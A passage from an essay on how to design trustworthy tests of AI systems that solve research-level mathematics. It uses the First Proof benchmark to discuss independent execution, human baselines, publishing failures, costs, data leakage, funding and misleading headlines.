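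If people suspect that humans secretly helped the system, somebody other than the developer has to run it and publish the logs. First Proof's organizers launched each entry on a new cloud server, restricted access to it, and collected the output themselves. Developers could prepare their harnesses as thoroughly as they liked beforehand, so having outsiders run the system didn't have to make the setup worse.

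People should take the test too, under the same conditions, because their results, good or bad, would be more informative than a comparison with an imagined expert. Nature reported that the systems in the June round didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but no mathematician had attempted all ten problems in 24 hours. The contributors had solved their own problems, in their own fields, taking from a few hours to four or five months. Mathematicians from neighboring fields might do worse than the AI systems on most of the problems. They might also solve the metric geometry problem on which no system made much progress, and which its author, Larry Guth, had proved in about two weeks of part-time work.

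Finally, the testers should publish every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom list unreported failures first among the weaknesses of announced AI results, and also mention undisclosed costs and human guidance. In October, OpenAI disclosed more than most companies do. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), it gave its model about 4,000 open problems, released results on 372, and claimed complete solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Without the figure of 4,000, readers couldn't have told whether the model solves 6% of open problems or almost all of them. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the problems.

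### What good tests cost

Held-out research problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable ones a year, and a problem can't serve as a held-out test once it is published. Trying one on a commercial model can also expose it, because companies keep users' chats for a while. For the second round, the organizers used a service whose provider promised to retain nothing, so they could not check the problems on the strongest public model.

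Grading also takes a lot of expert time. Thirty experts had to meet in person for two days, and they found many proofs that treated easy steps in great detail but skipped the hard ones. The June entries cost between $117 and $4,799 to run, and Abouzaid told Scientific American that some systems spent almost $1,000 on a problem and got it wrong. Lean removes most of the grading, but only if someone has already translated the problem statement correctly. It also can't check whether a proof is original or readable.

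Strict rules can exclude the strongest systems from an evaluation. First Proof tests only public models, so its June results did not cover the unreleased OpenAI model that had disproved the unit-distance conjecture three weeks earlier. Skeptics who want outsiders to run every test and enthusiasts who want to see the best system may have to accept two separate tests.

An evaluation's funding can also raise doubts. First Proof took donations from OpenAI and Anthropic after its first round, but doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. Contributors to the second round also had to agree not to work for AI companies for about six months. These precautions make the results more believable, but the employment restriction excludes some of the people who know the systems best.

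### Informing and manipulating

Honest designers can expect a test to change people's minds without manipulating them. Suppose an enthusiast gives the skeptic the best test in the table. The skeptic thinks the system has a 13.5% chance of passing, and expects their own estimate to stay at 10% when averaged over the two possible results. The enthusiast thinks the chance of passing is 81.5%, and so expects the skeptic's estimate to rise to about 55% on average. These expectations differ only because the two disagree about the system. Neither is tricking the other, provided that the enthusiast will publish a failure as prominently as a pass.

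A designer can mislead people even when every result is accurate. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect AI to struggle where humans do, so a designer could make AI look stupid by choosing simple questions it gets wrong, or brilliant by choosing problems that are hard for people and easy for machines. Designers can reduce this danger by explaining how they chose the tasks and printing human scores beside the AI's.

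Headlines can mislead in the same way. Scientific American gave the June results a C–, and Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* is subtitled "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". An AI company could have written, just as accurately, that one system solved most of a set of unpublished research problems in less than a day. A skeptic and an enthusiast could agree on a headline for every possible score before anyone runs the test.
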